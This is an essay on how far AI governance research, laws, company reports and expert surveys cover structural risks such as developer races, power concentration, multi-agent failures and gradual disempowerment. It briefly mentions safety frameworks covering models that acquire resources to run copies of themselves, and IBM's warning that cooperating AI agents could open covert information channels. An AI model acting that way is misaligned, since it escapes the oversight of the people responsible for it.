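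Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in Lawfare in 2019 that AI policy initiatives might take on too narrow a range of problems and solutions. A later forum post by Justin, a writer trying out governance as a career, argued that misuse and misalignment still dominated the discussion, which should worry us because they are the first dangers anyone would think of. He compared this to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who feared that Britain would run out of coal and so never considered what would happen if it kept burning it. Justin suggested copying climate science by tracking a few capabilities likely to cause trouble and projecting their effects. This is an amateur's argument without data on the field, but GovAI's output is consistent with it.

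Research on developers does reduce structural risk in one important way, because a licensing system or mandatory audit also binds a developer's competitors, even if lawmakers were thinking only of biological weapons. If such research counts, at least half of GovAI's research bears on competitive dynamics, and the strict figure of 1 in 22 is too low.

The field seems to deserve some credit for this, but the benefit is limited. A common testing rule stops developers in one jurisdiction from competing by cutting that test. It doesn't stop them from racing in other ways, and it doesn't bind rivals abroad. It also does nothing about a government that uses well-tested AI to entrench itself, or about workers who lose bargaining power to systems that work as intended.

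The field does better by Dafoe's own standard, which was to have trusted experts in place before the decisive moment. GovAI put about 80 people through three-month fellowships in 2025, up from fewer than 40 the year before, and about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. One of its researchers was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. Experts earn trust by answering the questions that officials have now. It is still unclear whether they will turn to arms races or concentrated power when they have the chance.

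### Economists and strategists outside the field

Many of the researchers who studied structural risk never called their work AI governance. In 2018 Dafoe cited Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on AI and economic growth, and Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI might affect incomes and unemployment. On nuclear war he cited Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, as well as Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who had written about how new technology makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. The economists who showed that pricing algorithms can learn to collude were also studying a structural risk.

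These disciplines have theories that fit AI well, some of them decades old. Dafoe draws on political scientist Robert Powell's work on commitment problems. Suppose a country expects AI to make a rival much stronger in five years. The rival may sincerely promise not to exploit its advantage, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The first country may then prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off with a bargain. Robert Jervis had argued in 1978 that war also becomes more tempting when technology favors attack over defense. Both theories explain, without using any machine learning, how AI could cause a war even if no software started it.

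This work should count as research on structural risk, whatever department the researcher works in. Someone who looked only at AI safety organizations would greatly overstate how neglected labor markets and nuclear stability are. Dafoe wanted governance researchers to see AI as a general-purpose technology that changes the economy and the balance of power, and he thought most economists and policy analysts already saw it that way.

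But this work doesn't cover everything in the 2018 agenda. A study of how AI affects wages doesn't establish what political power people would keep if their labor stopped being worth paying for. Academic strategists have studied rivalry between states for generations, but a race between private companies to automate their own research is newer, and those companies hold most of the relevant facts. These scholars also followed the interests of their own disciplines, and nobody assigned them the work. Their contribution is therefore evidence that others took up some of structural risk, but not that technical researchers planned this division of labor.

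The two groups seem to lack a connection. Pozniak and Sania rely on Thomas Schelling's 1960 theory of bargaining and threats, and on half a century of research about how leaders misread each other. Machine learning researchers have meanwhile become skilled at testing models. Yet the search found only a dozen papers that tested AI on foreign policy tasks. Writing such a paper requires both kinds of knowledge, and a division of labor gives neither group a reason to acquire the other's. The rules may have the same gap, since CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* puts multi-agent risk among the subjects that governance documents cover least.

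## Which risks laws, policies and company reports cover

Research on structural risk does little good until someone with authority acts on it. Legislatures, agencies and companies write down much of what they are trying to prevent, and several groups have counted the AI risks that appear in those documents. The counts are crude, since a bill can mention a danger without addressing it, but they help show whether the institutions that were supposed to handle structural risk have noticed it.

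### A thousand documents, sorted by a language model

The broadest count comes from a joint project of CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). CSET maintains AGORA, a collection of laws, bills, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. MIT researchers supplied a list of 24 risks, and the researchers used a language model to rate how thoroughly each document covered each risk. CSET reports that they compared five candidate models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first version, in October 2025, covered more than 950 documents, and an update in April 2026 covered more than 1,000.

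According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, multi-agent risk, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Devaluation here means that AI can produce so much of what people used to make that it destabilizes an economy and culture built on human work, a risk close to gradual disempowerment. So three of the five least covered risks are structural.

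Governance failure, meaning regulation that can't keep up with AI, is arguably structural too, and it ranks near the top for coverage, but that ranking is probably wrong. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* website says the finding is unreliable because the language model understood this category poorly. The later version warns more generally that the model overstates coverage when a document contains governance-related language, as most documents in this collection presumably do. The researchers are still systematically checking the classifications.

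The MIT researchers suggest that some topics may get more coverage because they are more mature, fit an existing regulatory concept, or already have technical or legal tools. The availability of tools, if it is the reason, would support Critch's argument that lawmakers demand what looks achievable. An agency can require a company to test for security flaws because such tests exist, but hardly anyone can test how a thousand companies' AI agents will behave together. The lack of rules on multi-agent risk would then be partly a result of the lack of technical work on it. But a ranking of topics can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that legislators hear more about hacking.

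### American federal documents

The ranking also doesn't show how much attention each risk receives. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures this for 684 US federal documents from AGORA, dated January 2020 to January 2026. It finds that 36.7% of them (the risk's "breadth") mention competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety. Of those, 16.3% (its "depth") give the risk good coverage, which requires a clear description of measures against it, typically a paragraph or more. About 6% of all the documents therefore cover it well.

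| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
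| Misalignment | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risk | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Competitive dynamics is the fourth most mentioned of the 24 risks, so the federal government has not overlooked structural risk altogether. Most mentions are brief, but 41 documents describe measures against racing, four times as many as describe measures against misalignment.

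However, some of those 251 documents may be meant to help a country win a race, not to prevent one. For example, a bill might warn of falling behind China to argue for faster development. Under the study's rules, such a bill should count only if it treats racing as a danger, but the classifier is known to apply labels too generously and may miss that distinction. National security was also the most frequently mentioned sector, appearing in 415 documents. If many of the 251 documents call for faster development, the count partly reflects support for racing rather than concern about it.

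The four structural risks at the bottom of the table, including inequality, have good coverage in at most nine documents. The depth figures for multi-agent risk and power centralization mean little, because one additional detailed document would have doubled the count.

Federal documents cover misalignment hardly more than inequality. They mostly deal with familiar problems, such as products that break or leak data, so they neglect unfamiliar risks in general, not only structural ones. This neglect matters less for misalignment, because hundreds of technical researchers work on it. They left structural risk to governance, so thin coverage of structural risk does more to weaken the case for dividing the work.

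The percentages are low partly because many of the documents are narrow. One is a section of a flood forecasting law that sets up fellowships in hydrology and lists AI as a possible research topic. Nobody would expect it to discuss arms races, but it counts as much as a major executive order. The collection also mixes laws in force with proposals, and it can't include classified documents. A risk that appears in only 1% of the documents could still be well controlled if one of them were a strong law.

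Hung and colleagues' explanations for the gaps fit structural risk well. Inequality and concentrated power raise questions about who should get what, and the parties disagree on the answers. The legal duties of AI agents are still unsettled. More generally, coverage tends to be thin where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible. This pattern is consistent with Critch's 2020 prediction that harms with no responsible party would stay neglected.

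### What large companies acknowledge

Companies might notice the race sooner than legislators because some of them are competing in it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked the public documents of 200 large listed companies for the same 24 risks. They took the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out and labeled relevant passages, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

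A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it. Even by this low standard, 32 of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of error from 54% to 70%.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
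|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 2.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent risk | 1% | 0.1% |
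| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% |

The 0.9% for competitive dynamics comes from a single company in the random sample, where each company represents nine of the top 1,000. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information business near the bottom of the top 1,000, published an e-book warning that competition might lead AI vendors to "cut corners or skip steps". This is a fair description of a race to the bottom, but it concerns other firms rather than Wolters Kluwer itself.

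A quarter of the largest companies acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, a structural risk that no federal document covered in depth. But most of these companies seem to be concerned about their own intellectual property rather than about what happens to an economy when human work loses its value. Most of the examples that Saeri and colleagues quote are about copyright. Disney, for instance, worried that the law might not protect works made with AI. The exception is Itochu, a Japanese trading company, which wrote that imitations of performers' voices damage the performers' incomes and their industry.

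IBM was the only company that acknowledged multi-agent risk. In the quoted passage, it warns that AI agents working together in the background could open covert channels for information. An engineer can work on this security problem without changing anyone's incentives.

Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' statements with experts' ratings from a separate survey. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. But companies whose role experts considered especially responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. This is consistent with companies mainly reporting what could hurt them and leaving out the harm they could do to others. Annual reports encourage this because they are meant to inform investors about threats to the company's finances. A company that gains power from AI has no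 reason to list that gain as a threat, and may have legal reasons not to.

Companies that build general-purpose AI models acknowledged the most risks, about eight each. Of the 13 such companies among the largest 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination, two acknowledged misalignment, and none acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralization.

That result doesn't extend to the whole industry. The study leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because they weren't listed companies when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have since written publicly and at length about the race. The sample did include Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind had discussed racing in its April 2025 strategy, yet the study recorded no acknowledgment of competitive dynamics by any of the 100 largest companies. The study concentrated its searches on each company's main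 website and counted a subsidiary's documents only if they clearly stated the parent's position, so its rules may have excluded the strategy. The zeros are therefore better evidence of what corporations tell investors and customers than of what their researchers know.

A company may also be acting to reduce a risk that it doesn't report. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk, while 68 acknowledged a risk. They rarely explained which risk a measure was meant to reduce, so outsiders can't tell a well-run company that says little from one that does nothing. Saeri and colleagues emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

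They propose standard reporting rules that would have every large company cover a common core of risks, plus others that match its sector and role. The precedent is climate reporting. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Companies would also state which measure addresses which risk. This works better for a bank facing fraud than for a developer in a competitive race, because the developer's own measures can't stop the race. Still, if every developer had to describe how competition affects its safety decisions, regulators would at least have evidence of the problem.

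### Europe's code and the developers' own frameworks

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a way to comply.

"Systemic risk" in European law differs from structural risk. The European Commission (2025) glosses it as "risks from the most advanced models". It depends on how capable a model is and how much harm it could do, not on whether the harm comes from incentives among many actors. If a terrorist uses one advanced model to build a biological weapon, that is a systemic risk in European law and a misuse risk in the terms used here. The pricing software that raised margins at German gas stations caused structural harm, but it falls outside systemic risk because it did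 not require an advanced general-purpose model.

A developer following the code has to identify the systemic risks of its model, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and repeat the process. CSET lists four risks that every developer must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
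- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

None of the four is structural by definition, though competition could make each of them worse. The Commission gives similar examples in a press release that ASIS International quotes, including loss of control and models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

The code can still cover structural risk, because developers must also look for risks beyond those four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that the types to consider include risks to public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with harm to democratic processes as one example. Under this requirement, a developer could examine whether its model would help a small group gain lasting political power.

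But under the code, each developer assesses only its own model. Every developer in a race could reasonably find that its latest model adds only a little to the danger, and the race would continue. To assess the race, someone would have to look at all the developers together. The code does help to a limited extent, because developers who follow it have less room to compete by skipping the four assessments.

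Developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, cover much the same risks. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) lists the code's four risks as its primary categories. Saeri and colleagues quote similar passages from older frameworks. In its May 2024 framework, Google covers automated hacking and models that could acquire resources to run copies of themselves, and adds that misaligned AI might require further measures. Amazon's framework includes AI that automates AI research. This comes close to covering the race between developers, because automated research could make all of them move faster, but Amazon treats it as a dangerous ability of one model that might speed up work on weapons and hacking.

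*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post published shortly before Anthropic released its Mythos model, scored 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks on how they cover 29 risks. A score of 0 means the document omits the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk, 2 means it has some provisions against the risk, and 3 means it also provides for enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The table gives the scores for five of the post's eight groups of risks.

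| Group of risks | Average of all 21 | Anthropic's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The two companies' voluntary frameworks scored higher than the EU's AI Act on alignment and security, where the Act got 1.3 and 0.5, but they had almost nothing on economic and societal risks. According to the post, this is because the companies cover risks when controlling them helps the companies keep selling AI, and ignore risks they contribute to, such as market concentration and lost jobs.

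These scores are one person's judgments. A safety framework tells a company when to hold back a model or guard it more closely. Unemployment policy doesn't belong in that kind of document, so a low score on it is little evidence of the company's motives. This explanation is weaker for racing, because competition affects whether a company keeps to its framework at all. Where a framework lets a developer relax its precautions in response to a rival, as in those GovAI studied, the company has recognized the race and given itself permission to keep up.

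### What general law already covers

All these counts focus on documents about AI. A law that never mentions AI can still reduce AI risks, but AGORA typically leaves such laws out. Hung and colleagues therefore warn that low coverage of a risk doesn't prove it is unregulated. General law helps much more with some structural risks than with others.

Finance has some of the best protection against multi-agent risk. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for any stock whose price moves too sharply. The pauses limit the damage from interacting algorithms, regardless of who owns them or how they work. Few other markets have anything similar, and competition law may not cover pricing programs that learn to collude.

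Labor law covers part of the harm to workers. In the United States, employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and most private-sector employees have the right to bargain collectively. German works councils have a say over technology that monitors employees. These rules can slow a change or make it fairer. But workers' bargaining power depends on employers needing them, so it shrinks if software can do the same work for less. Unemployment insurance is designed on the assumption that most people will find another job. Labor law therefore protects workers much better from bad jobs than from a general fall in the value of human work.

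Competition law is the main protection against power centralization. American authorities can challenge a merger that would substantially reduce competition, such as a leading AI developer buying its closest rivals, and can sue a company that uses unfair means to gain or keep a monopoly. But a company that becomes dominant because its AI is better has usually broken no competition law. Competition law also doesn't cover a government that uses AI to entrench itself, which is a matter for constitutions and courts.

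General law does least about the race between developers. Liability for accidents gives a company some reason to be careful, but much less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. Competition law can even make the race harder to slow, because its purpose is to keep companies competing. If several AI developers agreed to slow down, they might have to show that they weren't illegally restricting output. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering the slowdown or by exempting safety agreements. Either would take a new decision about AI, so existing general law doesn't fill the gap in AI-specific documents for this risk.

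## Whom experts hold responsible, and which risks lack an owner

The division-of-labor defense holds only if every serious structural risk has an owner with the duty, means and staff to reduce it. Thin coverage in laws and company reports suggests, but doesn't prove, that some risks have no such owner. Expert opinions are a second kind of evidence.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

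The study used the same 24 risks as the counts of laws and company reports. For each risk they knew about, experts rated severity over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Experts did this once assuming that organizations and governments add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

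| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5), no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

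The order of the four means little, because the margin of error for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6% and overlaps all the others. A "catastrophe" here is milder than in most writing about existential risk. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole were flourishing.

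The panel judged that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, and from the other three risks by about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large drop may only mean that a risk started higher. But dangerous capabilities started higher than racing and fell by a smaller proportion, so the panel may have thought racing easier to reduce once people try. The scenario assumes that they try, though, and getting companies and governments to make the effort is most of the problem in a race.

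### Who should act

Experts then rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Responsibility covered obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it had the necessary skills and resources), and causal influence (how much it contributed to the harm).

Experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median ratings of 4 or 5 for responsibility for nearly all the risks. They also gave 4 or 5 for most risks to "governance actors", a group that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies. They mostly gave 2 or 3 to members of the public affected by AI, though they thought this group was among the most vulnerable. For power centralization, they agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable.

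Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts came within one point of the median and more than half chose the median itself. A rating could therefore count as a consensus even if some experts called an actor moderately responsible and others called it primarily responsible. Experts agreed most at the top of the scale. They reached consensus on developers' responsibility for most risks, particularly malicious use and the safety of AI systems themselves. The study classifies multi-agent risk under AI system safety, and competitive dynamics and power centralization under social and economic harm.

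On multi-agent risk, experts also disagreed over whether the companies that supply computing power and data should answer for failures among other people's AI systems. This is the study's example of a disagreement that data can't settle, since the answer depends on a value judgment about how much blame a distant cause deserves. Government documents divide responsibility differently from the panel. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that they target AI developers and deployers (the companies that put AI to use) almost equally often.

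### What a panel can establish

The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk don't consider structural risks minor. When all 272 experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. So indifference among specialists can't explain why so few people work on power centralization.

The probabilities are less reliable. The panelists specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some panelists volunteered, and volunteers for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The ratings also predate the events of 2026, including the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic about limits on AI.

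Another problem with using the study as evidence about owners is that one score combines obligation, capability and causal influence. Suppose an expert thinks that a company should lead efforts against the race and is doing a lot to cause it, but has little power to stop it. That expert might well give the company a 4, the same score as for a regulator with full authority and only a modest obligation. The score doesn't cover staff. The study also didn't cover which remedies would work, so it provides no direct evidence about tractability.

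Panelists also used the word "responsible" differently, so two who gave very different ratings could still agree completely about what a government should do. One rated governance actors as "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court and that a government's job is to make somebody else address the risk. Another gave governments "extreme responsibility", more than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

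A high rating for a whole category doesn't identify an owner, because a category like "governance actor" covers everyone from a national legislature to a committee that writes technical standards. Experts could also rate two groups as primarily responsible for the same risk, whether both are working on it or each is leaving it to the other. Saeri and colleagues call the second situation an "accountability sink". They fear that developers' caution and government rules will weaken together, since competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules.

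Few panelists belonged to the groups they rated as most responsible. Of the 227 panelists whose type of employer the study lists, nine worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments. The results therefore show what specialists, mostly from outside these groups, expect of developers and officials, but not whether either group has accepted that responsibility.

### Three ways to lack an owner

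A useful way to find out whether a risk has an owner is to check who has a duty to reduce it, whether they have the means, and whether they have staff working on it. A risk can lack an owner because nobody studies it, so even a willing government wouldn't know what to do. Researchers may also understand a risk well while nobody has the authority or the tools to reduce it. Or several actors could reduce it, but each expects another to act, as in Critch's example of the unpaid medical bill.

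These failures need different remedies. A risk that nobody studies needs researchers, while one that nobody can act on needs a new legal power, institution or tool, and technical people may be able to build the tool. When several actors are waiting for each other, more reports on the danger may change nothing. Someone has to decide who goes first or how they can all act together.

### Races between developers

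No one has a clear legal duty to slow the AI race as a whole. Under the European code of practice, each developer assesses its own models. Governments have a general duty to protect the public, but most American federal documents that mention racing don't describe any detailed measures against it.

A developer can slow its own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026, and a national government can limit the developers under its jurisdiction, but binding developers in rival countries would take an agreement between governments. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that accompanies the Delphi study, notes that most current legislation works within countries rather than across them.

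Technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have worked on the problem by measuring how fast AI is advancing and arguing about what a limit should measure. But when Anthropic postponed its next model, it reassigned employees to areas such as alignment, which may make its own models safer without changing what its competitors do.

Shared responsibility fails when someone has to act first. Leading developers have asked for rules that would also bind their rivals, but a government that could impose such rules at home may worry that foreign developers will take the lead. The risk of a race therefore has several possible owners, each with a reason to wait, and further study of why races are dangerous wouldn't remove those reasons.

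The race can also weaken the institutions that might stop it. One panelist rated governance actors as highly vulnerable to competitive dynamics because a change in the political climate can shift a public institute's priorities. The panelist gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example, and also thought that racing makes companies lobby more for deregulation.

Another panelist was more hopeful and suggested that developers create a mutual, an insurance company owned by the companies it insures. Members would help pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to inspect the others and insist on minimum standards. The idea has some appeal because every developer wants to avoid a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry. It would also give the race something close to an owner. But a mutual can't pay for losses far larger than its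 members' combined wealth, and it can't control a developer that refuses to join. The panelist was less certain about the international race.

### Power centralization

The authorities that deal with concentrated power each cover part of it. One panelist imagined that the three largest AI companies gain power by collecting a critical mass of data, then sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. A competition authority could ask whether the companies had broken the law to become dominant. A privacy regulator could examine the sale, and a court could rule on the surveillance. All three have a duty, some power and professional staff.

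But each might find its own part of the arrangement lawful, and none has the job of judging the overall result, in which a few companies and a government have gained lasting control over everyone else. A legislature could give someone that job, but its members may belong to the party that benefits from the surveillance. The actors most able to prevent the concentration of power often stand to gain the most from it. Another panelist called power centralization perhaps the "most stubbornly persistent risk" because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

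Competition agencies employ many economists and lawyers, but mainly to protect markets. Few AI safety or governance researchers work on concentrated power, though political scientists have long studied how rulers entrench themselves. The more serious gap is that nobody has both the authority to deal with companies and governments together and a strong reason to use it.

One panelist thought pragmatic measures would be too small to help. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, accounted for 38% of its value, and most were by then AI companies. The panelist expected reversing this trend to take regulation on an unprecedented scale. But a company's share of the stock market reflects the profits investors expect from it, and a company can be very valuable without having much political power, so an authority responsible for this risk would need a better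 measure.

### Failures among interacting AI systems

Suppose a retailer's AI agent reads a false report of a shortage and orders early, and the supplier's agent raises its price. Other retailers' agents treat the higher price as confirmation and order early too, which causes a real shortage. Every agent has followed its instructions. Each retailer can answer for its own agent, and the developer can answer for the underlying model, but neither they nor the cloud company that carried the messages is responsible for the market as a whole.

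The experts on the panel differed on who is responsible. One considered infrastructure companies highly responsible, because they could require agents to prove their identity before making sensitive requests. This would help against impostors, but in the example every order came from a genuine agent. Another considered multi-agent systems mainly a catalyst for other risks, which transparency and proper controls on AI systems could reduce. If so, these risks may not need an owner beyond the people responsible for each system. The pricing algorithms that learned to collude are a counterexample, since each was doing what its owner wanted. A third panelist imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, and asked who could audit them.

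Retailers and suppliers who deal directly with one another have no equivalent of the automatic trading pauses that protect financial markets. Technical researchers could help design one.

On the Delphi panel, 109 experts considered themselves knowledgeable about this risk, more than for racing or power centralization, but the 2025 count of AI safety organizations found only a handful of people in groups devoted to it. The larger obstacle is that several parties could reduce the risk, and each can reasonably argue that another should act. Research can show which of them could prevent a failure most cheaply, but a legislature or court still has to decide which of them is required to do so.

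### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system plotting to take over. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. A ruler who needs productive workers and willing soldiers has a reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content, even if nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

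In the economy, the two kinds of influence are closely connected. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of that output at about 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because other people will pay for their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, workers earn less, and their wants have less influence on what the economy produces.

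This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers and workers also have less reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to have soon. People then become less skilled, which makes automation more attractive. This cycle can begin before machines are able to do the work.

The same change affects governments. Suppose a state raises 80% of its tax revenue from wages. A general strike would quickly cut off most of that revenue. If AI companies paid 80% of the taxes instead, a strike would threaten at most 20% of the state's revenue. Citizens may still be able to vote, but their government would have less to lose by ignoring them or weakening their rights.

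People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. But the companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend next time. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily notice the problem and stop it together. The institutions that normally restrain one another would be growing less responsive to human interests at the same time.

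Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but lose their influence. If human income doubled from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grew from 150 to 2,000, people's share of all income would fall from two-thirds to a tenth. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

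Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent people from losing influence, because a perfectly obedient system can still replace a worker, an official or an artist. Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and governance to estimate how much influence people have lost, protect human influence, and better understand how large numbers of actors and systems interact across a civilization. They offer some proposals but emphasize that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

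Responsibility for preventing gradual disempowerment is even more scattered than that for preventing concentrated power. A labor ministry deals with jobs and an election authority with votes, but neither has to assess whether people as a whole are losing influence. The Delphi study also splits the subject among loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort, inequality and power centralization.

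Panelists disagreed about who should prevent the loss of human agency. One, who mentioned gradual disempowerment as a reason for giving catastrophe a 10% chance, held the individual user primarily responsible and hoped for better critical thinking. Another held general-purpose developers primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. Holding the user responsible makes sense when someone relies too much on a chatbot, but not for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a worker who refuses to use AI may lose the job to someone who uses it.

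Governments could address part of the problem by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. That would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could still have less say in economic decisions. People who live on public payments can't gain influence by withholding their labor.

Few people work on the problem directly. Kulveit's five co-authors include the machine learning researchers Krueger and David Duvenaud, and their work shows that technical people can help diagnose a political and economic risk. But if a government asked what to do, researchers could offer only a list of research directions. Of the four risks, this one comes closest to lacking an owner because too few people have studied it.

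### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for treating society as too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so in their account society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects some people to organize against AI, others to organize in response, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. The trend could therefore split, reverse or break off suddenly.

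He also stresses that people act on what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. In the same way, the belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could cause strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before it comes true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, whether or not the technology arrives.

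The criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and resist, but they mostly explain how resistance could fail. An account of the likely future would also have to explain when it succeeds, since workers and voters have often changed the course of a new technology.

Opposition is also a poor substitute for an owner. It may lead to a useful law or to a civil war, and Jedlička himself thinks the most serious disruption could come from these reactions. Its power also depends on timing, since a strike works while employers need the strikers. A movement that forms before AI can do most jobs therefore has much more power than one that forms afterward. People may well act early enough if Jedlička is right that they respond to what they expect, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument becomes much stronger if they wait until the loss is obvious.

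### Markets, courts and elections

A defender of the present division of labor can object that societies handle many diffuse harms without a named owner, so requiring one actor with the duty, the means and the staff may be asking too much. Nobody is in charge of supplying a large city with bread, yet the shops have bread every morning. Courts make manufacturers pay for dangerous products, and voters remove governments that let the air get too dirty.

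But these arrangements only work under certain conditions. Customers must be able to recognize a bad product and buy another. Courts can help only if a victim can identify the cause and the defendant has enough money to pay. Elections help only if voters notice the harm while they can still remove the people in power.

Many failures among AI agents meet these conditions. A company will replace a purchasing agent that keeps losing money, and insurers can charge more to cover agents that behave badly. Engineers can learn from small, frequent failures. Markets do less to correct collusion between pricing algorithms, because the sellers profit and the customers may never know why they are paying more.

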